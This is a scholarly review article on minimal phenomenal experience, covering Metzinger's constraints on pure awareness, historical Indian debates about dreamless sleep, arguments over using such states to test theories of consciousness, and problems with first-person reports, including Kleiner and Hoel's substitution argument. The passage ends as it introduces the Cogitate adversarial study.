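# Minimal Phenomenal Experience as a Test of Theories of Consciousness: Reports, Brain Recordings and Their Confounds

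## What minimal phenomenal experience is

Minimal phenomenal experience (MPE) is the simplest form that conscious experience could take. Researchers use the term for a state in which a person is conscious but has no thoughts, perceptions or sense of being someone, and perhaps no sense of time or place. Whether such a state ever occurs is an open question. Most people who say they have been in one are meditators, though a few people describe something similar in deep, dreamless sleep.

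In *Minimal phenomenal experience*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2020) quotes a report that Robert Forman, a scholar of mysticism, published in 1986. The writer had been meditating alone all morning when someone knocked on the door. The writer heard the knock clearly and did not feel they had woken up to hear it, but realised that for an unknown length of time beforehand, nothing at all had been on their mind: "I had been awake but with no content for my consciousness."

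That sentence is hard either to accept at face value or to dismiss. The writer claims to have been conscious without being conscious of anything. Ordinarily, being conscious means being conscious of something, such as a sound, a worry or an aching knee, and a mind without any of these would seem to be unconscious. The writer also made the claim after the knock, when hearing, thinking and memory had resumed, about a period that by the same account held nothing to remember. There may have been an experience with almost nothing in it. Or the writer may have been unconscious and misread the gap afterwards, or had an ordinary experience of a silent room that seemed too faint to mention.

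### What "conscious" and "contentless" mean

"Conscious" here means *phenomenally conscious*, and *experience* is another word for phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the creature to be in it, as there is with toothache but presumably not with growing hair. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, which the review *Consciousness in the Brain* defines as information that is available for reasoning, decisions, voluntary action and speech. A *report* is any deliberate sign by which people say what they experience or experienced, whether in words, as a rating or with a button press, and it always draws on access. Reports of MPE are therefore awkward evidence, because researchers want to know about the experience but learn only what the person could later put to use.

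*Content* is what an experience is of, such as a colour, a sound, a thought or a bodily feeling. *Pure awareness* is the experience, reported mainly by meditators, of being aware without being aware of any object. It is the main candidate for MPE, but the terms differ in meaning because MPE refers to whatever the simplest experience turns out to be. Metzinger allows for other candidates, including the states of people under low doses of anaesthetic or emerging from a coma.

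Much of the argument over pure awareness is about what "contentless" means. In the weaker sense, a contentless experience has no sensory or conceptual content, such as sights, sounds, bodily feelings, images or thoughts. In the stronger sense, it has no representational content at all, so nothing in the experience stands for anything, inside or outside the person. An experience could easily be contentless in only the weaker sense.

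Metzinger hypothesizes that pure awareness is the brain's model of its own tonic alertness, the slowly changing level of wakeful readiness that does not depend on any stimulus. The model is roughly like a pressure gauge, which shows something real about a boiler without showing any object in it. A person with only this sort of model active might sincerely describe the experience as empty. The experience would lack sights and thoughts, but it would still have content, because it would represent the person's alertness.

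Josipovic (2025), in *Without birth, without death*, holds that awareness of this kind is non-representational. His disagreement with Metzinger is partly verbal, because he uses "representation" for concepts, schemas, propositions and symbols, and explicitly not for neural representation, while the model of alertness that Metzinger proposes is neither conceptual nor symbolic. But they also disagree in substance, because Josipovic regards this awareness as a unique kind and warns against explaining it as mislabelled wakefulness or attention.

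Woods, Windt and Carter (2022), in *Evidence synthesis indicates contentless experiences in meditation are neither truly contentless nor identical*, define content most broadly, as any subjective quality that contributes to what an experience is like. If a meditator describes "thoughtless silence", the experience lacks thought but still has silence as a content. Applying this definition to expert texts from three meditation traditions, they found plenty of content in supposedly contentless states, including calm, joy and a feeling of freedom. This does little to discredit the meditators' descriptions, because the definition makes a wholly contentless experience almost impossible. An experience with no subjective quality would be like nothing, and so would not be an experience. The finding does weaken an older scholarly argument that all such states must be identical because none of them contains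 anything in which they could differ.

### Where the idea came from

The question of whether consciousness can exist without content is much older than the term "minimal phenomenal experience". Evan Thompson, in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), traces it to the earliest Upanishads, Indian texts of the seventh century BCE that name dreamless sleep as one of the main states of the self. The Mandukya Upanishad adds a fourth state, *turiya*, to waking, dreaming and sleep. In this state, a person perceives neither what is inside nor what is outside. Srinivasan (2020), in *Consciousness Without Content*, starts from *turiya* to examine this question.

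By the third or fourth century CE, the Yoga school had argued that deep sleep is a form of consciousness without an object, and Advaita Vedānta later argued the same. Someone who wakes from a dreamless sleep can say "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything". According to both schools, the speaker is remembering. Memories come from traces left by earlier experiences, so the speaker must have experienced the peaceful blank while it lasted.

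The rival Nyāya school replied that the sleeper remembers nothing of the kind. The sleeper wakes, feels rested and silently infers that, having been in a special state with senses and mind shut down, they knew nothing. Advaita philosophers challenged the premises by asking how the sleeper knows that the mind had shut down. If the answer is "because I knew nothing", the argument is circular. If the answer is that people feel refreshed after the mind has shut down, somebody must first have established that connection, which again requires knowing that the mind had shut down. A modern follower of Nyāya could cite brain recordings, but to learn which recordings go with an absence of experience, researchers have had to ask sleepers what they remember.

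Windt (2015) explains in *Just in Time* that doctrine influenced both schools' answers. Advaita thinkers identify the self with pure consciousness, so for them, if consciousness lapsed every night, the self would too. Nyāya thinkers hold that cognition always has an object distinct from itself, which rules out an objectless state.

Many early Buddhist theories divide consciousness into separate moments, so they have to explain how a person persists through the gaps. Theravāda thinkers proposed a passive "life-continuum" (*bhavaṅga*), and Yogācāra thinkers proposed a "store consciousness" (*ālaya-vijñāna*). Each school held that its version continues through dreamless sleep. Srinivasan notes that some interpreters take both to be unconscious. If they are right, neither is a precedent for MPE.

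Thompson brought the Indian debate into cognitive science to question what he calls the default view, that consciousness is what disappears in dreamless sleep. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had defined consciousness in almost those words. Thompson argues only that people could have accurate memories of dreamless sleep, which is enough to show that experience in such sleep is possible.

*Just in Time*, Windt's commentary on Thompson, introduced the term "minimal phenomenal experience" for the simplest form of phenomenal consciousness. Windt starts from dreams. Even in a very sparse dream, with no body and no scenery, the dreamer still seems to be somewhere (a *here*) at some moment (a *now*). She argues that the *here* involves a rudimentary self, because it sets a located point apart from the space around it, but that the *now* does not. Without the *here*, only a bare sense of the present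 and of duration remains, and it belongs to nobody in particular. She suggests that experience in dreamless sleep would be like this, and researchers have since explored the possibility by interviewing sleepers.

Metzinger credits Windt with the term but starts from meditation rather than sleep. He and Olaf Blanke had looked for the simplest form of self-consciousness in 2009, and he then turned to the simplest form of any consciousness. Meditators often describe pure awareness as timeless, and Metzinger's working hypothesis is that MPE includes no experience of time, whereas Windt holds that it includes only the experience of time. Both can be right only if they are describing different states, and Metzinger allows that there may be several equally simple states rather than a single minimum.

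### Metzinger's six constraints

Metzinger drew six constraints on MPE from sixteen descriptions, ranging from reports by people practising Transcendental Meditation to classical Tibetan Buddhist texts. A state need not meet all six, because Metzinger treats MPE as a cluster concept. A state can fit the concept more or less closely, depending on how many of the features it has and how strongly it has them.

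**Wakefulness**, a feeling of being awake and clear, is the most common element in the reports. Metzinger uses the word only for this feeling, not for the physical arousal of the brain, because each can occur without the other. Some patients with severe brain injuries cycle between sleeping and waking, apparently without any experience, and some meditators say they have felt awake during dreamless sleep.

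**Low complexity** means that the experience has little or no content, which is a matter of degree. If only thinking has to stop, walking through a wood with a completely quiet mind qualifies, even though the walker still sees the trees. A stricter standard requires perception, bodily feeling and emotion to stop too, and episodes that meet it are much rarer. Metzinger calls them full absorption, and the meditator who heard the knock seems to describe one.

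**Self-luminosity** covers talk of radiance, brilliance or "clear light". Metzinger compares it to a candle in a dark room, which makes itself visible along with everything else. Such talk is frequent in Tibetan sources and rare in Western reports, and he suspects that it may be a metaphor for wakefulness and may drop out of the final concept. He also quotes an instruction in the *Tibetan Book of the Dead* to gaze into a brilliant expanse, but admits that gazing and brilliance suggest a viewer and something like vision. The book is a work of religious instruction, and nobody can say whether it records any particular person's experience.

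**Introspective availability** means that a person can sometimes attend to consciousness itself. G. E. Moore found this difficult in 1903. When he examined the sensation of blue, he found the blue easily, but the awareness of it seemed to vanish. He thought a person could still make out the awareness by looking attentively and knowing that there was something to look for. The constraint requires only that the state be open to attention. Effortful attention reintroduces a subject who attends and an object of attention. Pure awareness lacks this structure, so the effort can at most lead up to it.

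**Epistemicity** is a feeling of knowing, without knowing anything in particular. Metzinger stresses that it is only a feeling, and that hallucinations and delusions can have it too. Meditators sometimes come away certain that they have encountered something ultimate, but that certainty may be part of the experience rather than evidence about the world.

**Transparency and opacity** are the two ends of a scale. A representation is transparent when the person does not experience it as a representation. Someone looking at a table, for example, seems to see the table itself. A representation is opaque when the person does experience it as a representation, as with a thought they realize might be false or a dream they know is a dream. MPE can fall anywhere on the scale. Metzinger suggests that it is present but transparent in everyday life, and that people overlook it. He predicts that if it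 became opaque while someone was also seeing and hearing, the whole scene would seem to consist of awareness. Josipovic describes such an experience, in which even the floor seems to be made of awareness, and adds that falling on it would still hurt.

The concept of MPE is so broad that it is easy to apply, which also makes it hard to refute. Two laboratories could both say they were studying MPE even if one recruited people with quiet minds and open eyes and the other recruited people in full absorption. Metzinger also concedes that the literature contains fewer clear-cut reports than scholars had assumed.

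### States that resemble it

*Nondual awareness* is awareness without a division between subject and object. Josipovic uses the term whatever else the experience contains, so a person could have nondual awareness while washing the dishes and hearing noise from the street. Pure awareness, in his usage, is nondual awareness with no other content. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, also define the two separately. They call the possibility of a state entirely without content very controversial, and suggest more cautiously that some states may lack *ordinary* content. A brain recording from someone in nondual awareness with open eyes therefore can't be treated as a recording of MPE without further argument.

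Minimal phenomenal experience also differs from a blank mind. People who drift off while reading may find, when asked, that they were thinking of nothing and taking in nothing. Metzinger excludes such lapses, in which attention is completely detached from perception. The meditators describe a vivid, steady clarity, whereas people may notice a blank only once it is over. This contrast rests on how people describe the two states, so it can't be more precise than their descriptions.

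MPE is a conscious experience, whereas an unconscious person experiences nothing at all. Deep anaesthesia is the usual example of unconsciousness. Some meditators also report *cessation*, which they describe afterwards as a complete gap in experience. Josipovic distinguishes it from nondual awareness, in which a person is conscious throughout. Someone coming out of either MPE or unconsciousness might well say that there was nothing there.

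### The rival theories

Four theories of consciousness matter most in the debate over whether MPE can occur. According to *global neuronal workspace theory* (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across a network that links frontal, parietal and sensory areas. According to *higher-order theory*, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. *Integrated information theory* (IIT), which *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) summarises, identifies consciousness with the integrated causal structure of a physical system, whatever task the system performs. According to *recurrent processing theory*, feedback loops within the brain's sensory areas are enough for conscious perception.

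## Why the simplest experience is proposed as a test case

All four theories are about consciousness in general, but researchers have tested them mostly on people looking at pictures or listening to sounds. A person who is conscious with nothing to see, hear or think about would be a very different test. Metzinger and others hope that studying such a state could show that a theory is wrong, and that it could also reveal what consciousness itself is. The second hope rests on a separate argument that needs much more evidence.

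### The counterexample argument

Suppose that, according to some theory, a feature F is necessary for consciousness. F might be part of the experience, such as a sense of self, or it might be a process in the brain. The counterexample argument then runs:

1. If the theory is true, every experience has F.
2. At least one experience has occurred without F.
3. Therefore, the theory is false.

One genuine case is enough to refute a claim about all conscious experience, just as the platypus refutes the claim that no mammal lays eggs. This holds even if the case is rare and other people's experiences are nothing like it.

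In *Meditation and Self-Awareness*, Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026) examine the *ubiquity thesis*, which holds that every case of consciousness includes a current awareness of oneself. The thesis is false if even one meditator was ever conscious without any sense of being someone. Lang and colleagues reject it, drawing on Metzinger's work, but they give meditation only limited authority as a source of philosophical insight. Lang and Viertbauer (2026) explain in their *Editorial* to the same journal issue that the three philosophers mean non-religious meditation without a goal, which they distinguish from hallucination, suggestion and trance. This restriction protects premise 2, since a meditator who expects to lose the self might report having lost it for that reason alone.

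An experience with rich content can also refute a theory. *The Elephant and the Blind* (Metzinger, 2024) includes a report from a meditator who had very clear sensations, feelings and thoughts for about twenty hours but could no longer find an "I". If the report is accurate, it is as good a counterexample to the ubiquity thesis as a completely empty state would be. An emptier state has the advantage of lacking many features at once. Metzinger used older reports and texts to list what people describe as missing: objects, movement, the passage of time, thought, a self, boundaries and a point of view. A single state without any of these would count against every theory that requires one of them. A mistake in the report would not necessarily invalidate the whole test, because someone who was wrong about the absence of time could still be right about the absence of a self.

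Premise 2 does need evidence, though. Mainz University's *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Project*, the web page of Metzinger's research network, lists as a background assumption that consciousness can occur without self-consciousness, a representation of time or a sense of being located in space. That assumption is reasonable for deciding which states to study, but using it to argue against the ubiquity thesis would assume the conclusion.

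### The isolation argument

Metzinger wants more than refutations. His 2024 book opens with a sentence from the third-century philosopher Plotinus, who thought that people can learn what something really is only by studying it with nothing added. In a press release, Mainz University's *Awareness without a sense of self*, Metzinger describes his working hypothesis as the idea that pure consciousness is the simplest form of conscious experience, and his goal as an explanation of human consciousness on that basis. The argument behind this plan is:

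1. Some experience, E, is so simple that taking anything more away from it would leave no experience.
2. What remains in E is also present in every other experience.
3. Therefore, by studying E, researchers can learn what all consciousness has in common.

Metzinger does not treat premise 1 as settled. After collecting hundreds of reports, he still calls pure awareness only the "prime candidate" for the simplest experience. *The Quality of Consciousness*, a review of his book, quotes the passage.

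Premise 2, the universality premise, does not follow from premise 1. A sledge and a raft are both vehicles with almost no unnecessary parts, but they have no parts in common, and a car contains neither. Similarly, bare wakefulness might be one simple way of being conscious, and a faint smell with nothing else present might be another. People sometimes state premise 1 as the claim that E lacks everything *inessential* to consciousness. That version already includes the universality premise, because we can know that what remains is essential only if we know that every other experience has it too.

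On its own, E would support a weaker conclusion. Since E is an experience, it must have any feature that all experiences share. If E contains no sense of self, a sense of self is not such a feature. A second simple experience of a different kind would narrow the search further. Windt's sleeper has a bare sense of time and Metzinger's meditator has none, so if both exist, a sense of time can be ruled out too. But this only applies the counterexample argument to one feature after another, so it can eliminate candidates and might eliminate all of them.

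Direct evidence for the universality premise is hard to find. To show that experience has a certain feature, philosophers often compare two experiences that differ only in that feature, such as hearing the same sentence before and after learning the language. Metzinger points out that this method fails for wakefulness if wakefulness is part of every experience, because there would be no experience without it to use for comparison. He also thinks most people overlook wakefulness, so if someone looked for it and found nothing, he would not count that as evidence against his view.

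Some of the meditators in Metzinger's book report noticing MPE during ordinary life. One describes a peaceful wakefulness that is present even at a funfair or a Christmas market. Such reports show at most that this wakefulness can accompany a rich experience. They come mainly from people who have practised noticing it, or perhaps producing it, so they are not evidence about people without that practice. In 2020, Metzinger left open whether MPE underlies all other experience.

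### Minimal model explanation

Metzinger hopes the simplest experience will provide a *minimal model explanation*, an idea he takes from the philosopher of science Robert Batterman. Such an explanation includes only the factors that make a difference to whether a phenomenon occurs. Metzinger's historical examples include the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and treats its molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, but this hardly matters for most gases under ordinary conditions.

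For consciousness, researchers would first have to establish whether being conscious has a character of its own, whether that character ever occurs by itself and whether anyone can describe it precisely. They would then look for the few causal factors that produce it, leaving out most of the brain's detail and adding it back later. Metzinger contrasts this approach with a maximal model, which would capture everything the brain does and which he considers unattainable. He also offers the approach as an alternative to the established search for neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal brain activity sufficient for an experience.

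The word "minimal" can be misleading because a model of the simplest form of consciousness differs from a simple model of consciousness, a distinction the philosopher Wanja Wiese draws in *Minimal models of consciousness*. The ideal gas law is a simple model of all gases, whereas a detailed account of helium is a model of a simple gas. Likewise, a complete account of MPE might explain nothing about seeing or worrying. It would be a model of consciousness in general only if the universality premise were true.

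Wiese also thinks that a full explanation of Batterman's kind is too ambitious for now. Batterman and his colleague Collin Rice require it to identify the factors that different systems share and to show why those factors matter, why other details do not, and why such different systems have them in common. Physicists know which things are gases, but scientists still disagree about which animals are conscious and know even less about artificial systems. They therefore cannot yet identify what all conscious systems share, let alone explain it.

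Metzinger had already conceded part of this by presenting his minimal model as a heuristic strategy, "something very benign and modest". The model is a sensible way to choose what to study first, but using it to explain all consciousness would require knowledge that nobody has.

### Wiese's minimal unifying model

Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, proposes starting from existing theories instead of from an experience. His *minimal unifying model* would contain only assumptions that many theories share. It would specify properties that are necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for consciousness. It would describe them loosely so that researchers could add detail later, as one might describe a colour first as blue and then as azure.

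Wiese's candidate is *information generation*, an idea from Kanai and colleagues. A system generates information in this sense if it stores information in compressed form and later uses it to build a detailed representation suited to the system's current purposes. Someone planning a walk through a familiar town does something like this. Kanai and colleagues were open to the idea that information generation might be sufficient for consciousness, which would make even some fairly simple neural networks conscious. Wiese keeps only the claim that it is necessary, partly because people may be able to hold information in working memory unconsciously. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, adds two candidates, precision and complexity. Precision is roughly how reliable the brain takes a signal to be, and complexity is roughly how elaborate a model it uses to interpret the signal.

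MPE does not fit this scheme well. Wiese developed the scheme for *structured consciousness*, in which a person experiences things in relation to one another in space and time, and from a point of view. He accepts that MPE, which has no such structure, may not require information generation. He also thinks a model of MPE could not be a minimal unifying model, because most theories are about structured consciousness and share no assumptions about anything simpler. He regards the two projects as complementary.

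Theorists could also respond to a genuine case of MPE by restricting their theory to structured consciousness and saying it was never meant to cover experiences this bare. That would protect the theory from the counterexample, but the theory would no longer apply to all consciousness.

Wiese anticipates the objection that it is too early to unify theories of consciousness. Physicists want to unite quantum mechanics and general relativity because both are well established, whereas theories of consciousness compete with one another and could all be false. On this view, the field needs more specific theories with new predictions, and a vaguer model would be a step backwards. Wiese replies that a theory of consciousness must both define what needs explaining and explain it, and that a unifying model helps mainly with the definition. Researchers could still derive predictions from it by adding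 assumptions.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* casts some doubt on this reply. The theories define "consciousness" differently, and their supporters may not want to give up their own definitions for a compromise. Agreement between the theories could also be misleading, because if they all grew out of studies of perception, they might share an assumption that is true of perception but false of other experiences. A genuine case of MPE is one of the few things that could expose such an assumption.

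### Consciousness as a unique kind

Josipovic and Miskovic (2020), in *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, doubt that people get closer to consciousness itself by having less on their minds. A common way of classifying conscious states uses two scales, level of arousal and amount of content. Ordinary waking life is high on both, and MPE, as Josipovic and Miskovic use the term, is low on both. They argue that consciousness as such is nondual awareness, which is not a point on these scales. They regard it as a unique kind because it knows itself to be aware without representing itself.

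Josipovic and Miskovic use a traditional comparison of awareness to a mirror. The contents of experience are the images in the mirror, and arousal is the light in the room. The mirror needs some light to reflect anything, but beyond that, neither the brightness nor the number of images changes it. If awareness is like this, it can be plainly present in a busy mind and not in a silent one. They add that people often mistake mental silence for nondual awareness. Researchers who chose participants only for their lack of thoughts and perceptions might therefore record the wrong state.

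Part of this objection does not apply to Metzinger, who does not equate consciousness with a level of arousal. He also does not require an empty mind. In his survey instructions, he asked about awareness of awareness whether or not the person was experiencing anything else at the time.

They still disagree about representation. Josipovic and Miskovic accept that the brain may model its own arousal, which could help regulate wakefulness, but deny that this model is awareness. The mirror comparison makes their view easier to understand but gives little reason to accept it, since people might describe their experience the same way if the brain were representing its own alertness. Their warning about mental silence applies whichever side is right.

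### The isolated hemisphere

In a *hemispherotomy*, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The patient goes on living and talking with the other hemisphere, and nobody knows whether the isolated one has experiences. It receives almost no signals from the senses and cannot control any muscles, so it cannot report anything.

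Gauvry (2026), in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences (MPE)*, argues that this case calls into question the minimalist and universal assumptions of Metzinger's model. She considers the problem mainly epistemological, because Metzinger relies on people who can describe their experiences. If an isolated hemisphere has some dim experience, it might be simpler than any meditator's, or simple in a different way, but no description would ever reveal this. The hemisphere has also lost its connection to the brainstem, which helps to keep the cortex aroused, so it might be conscious without the tonic alertness that Metzinger says MPE represents. Gauvry also raises an ethical concern, because a hemisphere capable of experience might have a special moral status.

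Metzinger answers objections from Gauvry and the other contributors in his *Replik* (2026), and develops the concept of MPE further. The contributors write about the ubiquity thesis, the value of meditation as evidence, and spirituality and religion. Their papers and the reply appear in the same issue of the *Zeitschrift für Theologie und Philosophie*, which grew out of a Vienna symposium in June 2024.

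Metzinger's 2020 paper already contained a distinction that bears on Gauvry's case. He asked which conditions are sufficient for MPE in neurotypical humans and, separately, which are necessary for it in any system. Only the answer to the second question has to account for what happens in an isolated hemisphere. He also compared pure awareness in dreamless sleep to an "island of awareness", a state that sensory input does not shape and that a creature cannot express through movement, so he had allowed for experiences that nobody can detect from behaviour. Unlike an isolated hemisphere, however, a sleeper can report the experience after waking.

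### Which argument each objection damages

Gauvry's case weakens the isolation argument because the universality premise is a claim about every experience, and an isolated hemisphere may have experiences that nobody can compare with a meditator's. But nobody has shown that the hemisphere is conscious, so the case does not refute the premise and cannot serve as a counterexample to a theory. The case does not affect the counterexample argument, because the ubiquity thesis is false if even one meditator was conscious without a sense of self.

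The unique-kind objection also weakens the isolation argument, but at a different point. Josipovic and Miskovic accept the search for consciousness as such, and they think they know what it is. If they are right, though, researchers could remove all content from an experience and still be studying a state in which consciousness as such was not evident. Their view would help the counterexample argument, because a person who had nondual awareness during a busy day would be a counterexample to any theory that says consciousness requires a division between subject and object, without first having to empty their mind.

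Wiese's doubts about Batterman-style explanation limit what the isolation argument could achieve. Even if its premises were true, finding a common feature would not explain why all conscious systems have it. Evidence that the reported states differ from one another would also weaken the argument. Of these points, only Wiese's restriction to structured consciousness affects the counterexample argument, and it protects only theorists who are willing to give up a general theory. For other theorists, the open question is whether at least one person who reports such a state was conscious at the time and without the feature in question.

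## What counts as data for a theory of consciousness

Researchers have what a person said about an experience afterwards, and perhaps a brain recording. They must infer from these whether the person was conscious at a certain time, or whether the experience lacked some feature, because they can't observe either.

### From the experience to the evidence

A person has an experience, remembers it or introspects on it, makes a judgement about it, and reports that judgement, which the researcher then interprets. For example, the meditator who heard the knock at the door remembered something about the period before it, judged that the period had been empty, and put this into words for readers to interpret.

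*Introspection* means attending to an experience while it lasts. Effortful attention can disturb pure awareness, so most people rely on memory instead. They may then forget the experience altogether or fill a gap in their memory with something plausible.

*Judgement* can go wrong even if memory works. A person who remembers no thoughts may have had none, or may have had some without noticing them. People often notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops, and then realise that they had been hearing it. If asked a minute earlier, they would have sincerely said that the room was silent. A report of pure awareness is mostly a list of things that were absent, and each item on it could be mistaken in this way.

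The *report* is a further source of error. A meditator may use a teacher's vocabulary, want to please the researcher, or have to choose from answers on a form when none of them fits. Someone might also have an experience of pure awareness and never mention it, because they lacked a word for it or assumed they had dozed off.

The last link is the *researcher's reading*. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes a problem called conceptual bleed. A button press can support a theory only after a researcher has translated it into psychological terms such as "perception" or "experience", which rival theories define differently. Researchers can therefore end up using a theory to interpret the evidence that was supposed to test it. For example, if a participant says "I saw nothing", one researcher may conclude that there was no visual experience, while another may conclude that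 there was an experience the participant could not access.

Studies of vision have these problems too, but researchers can check the reports against the stimulus. If a participant reports a red square when there is one on the screen, the researcher can usually assume that the participant experienced it. Once researchers know which involuntary eye movements go with which reports, they can even track those movements instead of asking for reports on some trials. With pure awareness, nothing outside the meditator should be present when the experience occurs and absent when it does not, so researchers have to rely far more on the report.

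### Is the datum the experience or the report?

Philosophers disagree about where in this chain the data are. David Chalmers counts experiences themselves as data. In *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness* (1999), he says that the science of consciousness relates third-person data, about brains and behaviour, to first-person data about conscious experience. In *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* he says that the existence of such experiences is a datum for each of us. We can learn about them by attending to our own and by listening to what other people say about theirs. In the 2013 version of that essay, his example is someone listening to music. The sound, its effects on the ear and the auditory cortex, and anything the listener does or says are third-person data. A theory must also explain a further datum, what the music is like for the listener.

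Daniel Dennett thought that the science of consciousness could manage with third-person data alone. He called his method *heterophenomenology*, the phenomenology of someone other than oneself. Researchers record what people say about their experiences and treat it as an account of how things seem to the speaker, but stay neutral about whether it is true. The data are these reports and the beliefs they express, and researchers then try to explain why people say and believe these things.

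In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Max Velmans objects that third-person accounts of brain and behaviour cannot capture everything about experienced qualities. In his alternative, critical phenomenology, experimenters have experiences too and can describe them much as their subjects do. He argues that psychologists already work this way.

Suppose a meditator says, "I was aware, but not of anything." If the meditator is sincere, then for Dennett the report establishes that they believe this, and a theory of consciousness should explain the belief. One explanation is that an objectless experience occurred. Another is that the meditator lost track of a few minutes and described the gap in a phrase they had learned. If the second explanation accounted for everything the meditator said and did, there would be nothing left to explain under heterophenomenology. Defenders of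 the ubiquity thesis could therefore accept any number of such reports if they could explain them without supposing that the self was absent.

For Chalmers, the meditator's experience, if there was one, is a datum in its own right, and a theory that explained only the report would leave it out. But the researcher still has only the report, so it is no stronger as evidence. Meditators may be certain that they are having an experience now, but that certainty doesn't extend to this report, which is about the past and claims that something was missing. A researcher who meditates might have the experience and find it convincing, but colleagues would still have only a report.

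The dispute is mainly about what a finished theory has to explain. On either view, a report of pure awareness is fallible evidence that pure awareness occurred, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well other explanations account for the report.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the usual way of testing a theory, checking its predictions against people's reports, has a flaw that more or better reports would not fix.

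They start with the dataset from a single experiment, *o*, which has two parts. The *prediction data* are about the inside of the system, such as an EEG recording. The *inference data* are the reports or other behaviour from which the experimenter infers what the system is experiencing. A theorist applies the theory to the prediction data and gets pred(*o*), the set of experiences that the theory allows. The experimenter reads the reports and gets inf(*o*), a single inferred experience. The theory fails the test if

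inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. If the recording leads the theorist to predict that someone is seeing a cat, and the person says "dog", there is a mismatch. Either the prediction or the inference must then be wrong.

The argument goes as follows:

1. The theory is at least minimally informative. Whatever it predicts from one set of internal data, some other possible internal data would lead to an incompatible prediction.
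2. Reports and internal data are independent, so the internal data could change in this way while the report stayed the same.
3. For any report, there are therefore two possible systems that give the same report but receive incompatible predictions. Kleiner and Hoel call swapping one for the other a *substitution*.
4. The experimenter infers the same experience in both systems, because the reports are the same.
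5. One inferred experience cannot fit two incompatible predictions, so there is a mismatch for at least one of the systems.
6. The same reasoning works for every possible report. Either every inference from reports is wrong, or the theory is already false.

In a recurrent artificial neural network, signals can loop back to earlier stages, while in a feedforward network they only travel forward. A recurrent network can be "unfolded" into a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to integrated information theory (IIT), the recurrent network has some degree of consciousness and the feedforward network has none. An experimenter who judges by outputs must treat the two alike, so IIT appears to be wrong about one of them. Doerig and colleagues used this case against IIT in 2019. Kleiner and Hoel think the problem extends well beyond IIT, because a suitable computer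 could in principle reproduce any brain's reports, and most theories would make different predictions about the computer and the brain.

A theorist could avoid substitutions by tying experience to report. If consciousness is the information that a system can report, two systems with the same reports can't differ in what they experience. Kleiner and Hoel call this *strict dependence*, meaning that the prediction data are a function of the inference data across all conceivable datasets. They prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to test. If the predicted contents are always part of what the person can report, for instance, the prediction and the report can never disagree, so a researcher could work out the verdict from the experiment's design without running it.

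Kleiner and Hoel apply this second result to behaviourism and say that it arguably applies to global workspace theory. Whether it does depends on the version of the theory. Defining the workspace as whatever a person can report makes the theory untestable. But GNWT's supporters also say where in the brain the broadcast happens and when, and those claims can turn out to be wrong.

#### Replies

The most natural reply to the substitution argument is to test theories only on humans. An output that would be good evidence of experience in a person may be no evidence of it in a giant look-up table, and an experimenter who distrusts the table's reports can ignore a mismatch between them and a theory's predictions. The argument does assume that the same report is equally trustworthy whichever system produces it. Kleiner and Hoel answer that if researchers ignored non-human behaviour, they would have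 to accept a theory's implication that a complex animal felt no pain, even when it acted as though it did. They add that substitutions may be possible within human brains, especially when experimenters interfere with them by magnetic stimulation. Their first point is a good reason not to disregard animals, but it doesn't show that we must trust reports from every machine that can produce them.

Kleiner and Hoel think their argument poses a particular problem for consciousness research, even though every science compares predictions with measurements. They contrast it with the study of temperature, where physicists can measure the motion of molecules separately from the thermometer reading. In consciousness research, the system's physical state determines both the brain recording and the report. Someone who thinks that experiences *are* physical states of the brain could reply that when such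 a state causes a report, the experience causes it, much as heat causes a thermometer's reading. That would restore some trust in human reports, though it would not show which brain states are the experiences.

Some researchers, including supporters of IIT, propose judging theories by how well they fit the general structure of experience. Kleiner and Hoel reply that this structure doesn't single out one theory, so researchers would still need experiments to choose. Others propose following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists may keep the core of a theory after a failed prediction and revise the assumptions around it. But Lakatos still required a research programme to predict new facts.

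Kleiner and Hoel see two ways to avoid this problem. One is *lenient dependence*, in which the reports constrain the prediction data without fixing them, though they know of no current theory or method of testing that achieves this. The other is to suppose that experience itself affects the brain in ways we would not expect from the brain's physical state, which few neuroscientists would want to accept.

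#### What the argument means for MPE

The humans-only reply applies to reports of MPE, since they come from people, but two people can also give the same report when their brains are in different states. For example, two meditators might both say that they were aware of nothing, when one was in a state of pure awareness and the other dozed for a minute and described the gap in a teacher's words. A theory might correctly imply that only the first was conscious. An experimenter who took both reports at face value would then wrongly reject the theory. This could happen in any meditation study, even without magnetic stimulation or unfolded networks.

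Strict dependence is no better, because if experience is by definition whatever a person can report, no report of MPE could ever contradict the theory. The view also rules out, before any research is done, the possibility of an experience too minimal for the person to report anything about it.

### The Cogitate study

More careful experiments can't remove these problems of principle, but researchers can avoid tests that their own theory is bound to pass. Such tests have been a serious problem in the field. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 analysis by Yaron and colleagues, which found that an experiment's methods predicted which theory it would support, regardless of its results.

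Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, distinguishes neural correlates as data from neural correlates as hypotheses. If thirty meditators show less of a certain brain rhythm during reported pure awareness, that is a fact about those thirty recordings, and a later study can't refute it. New data can refute only a general hypothesis, such as that *any* brain with this activity is having this experience.

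In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The best-known example in consciousness research is the work of the Cogitate Consortium, whose results Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of GNWT and IIT helped design the study and registered their predictions, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

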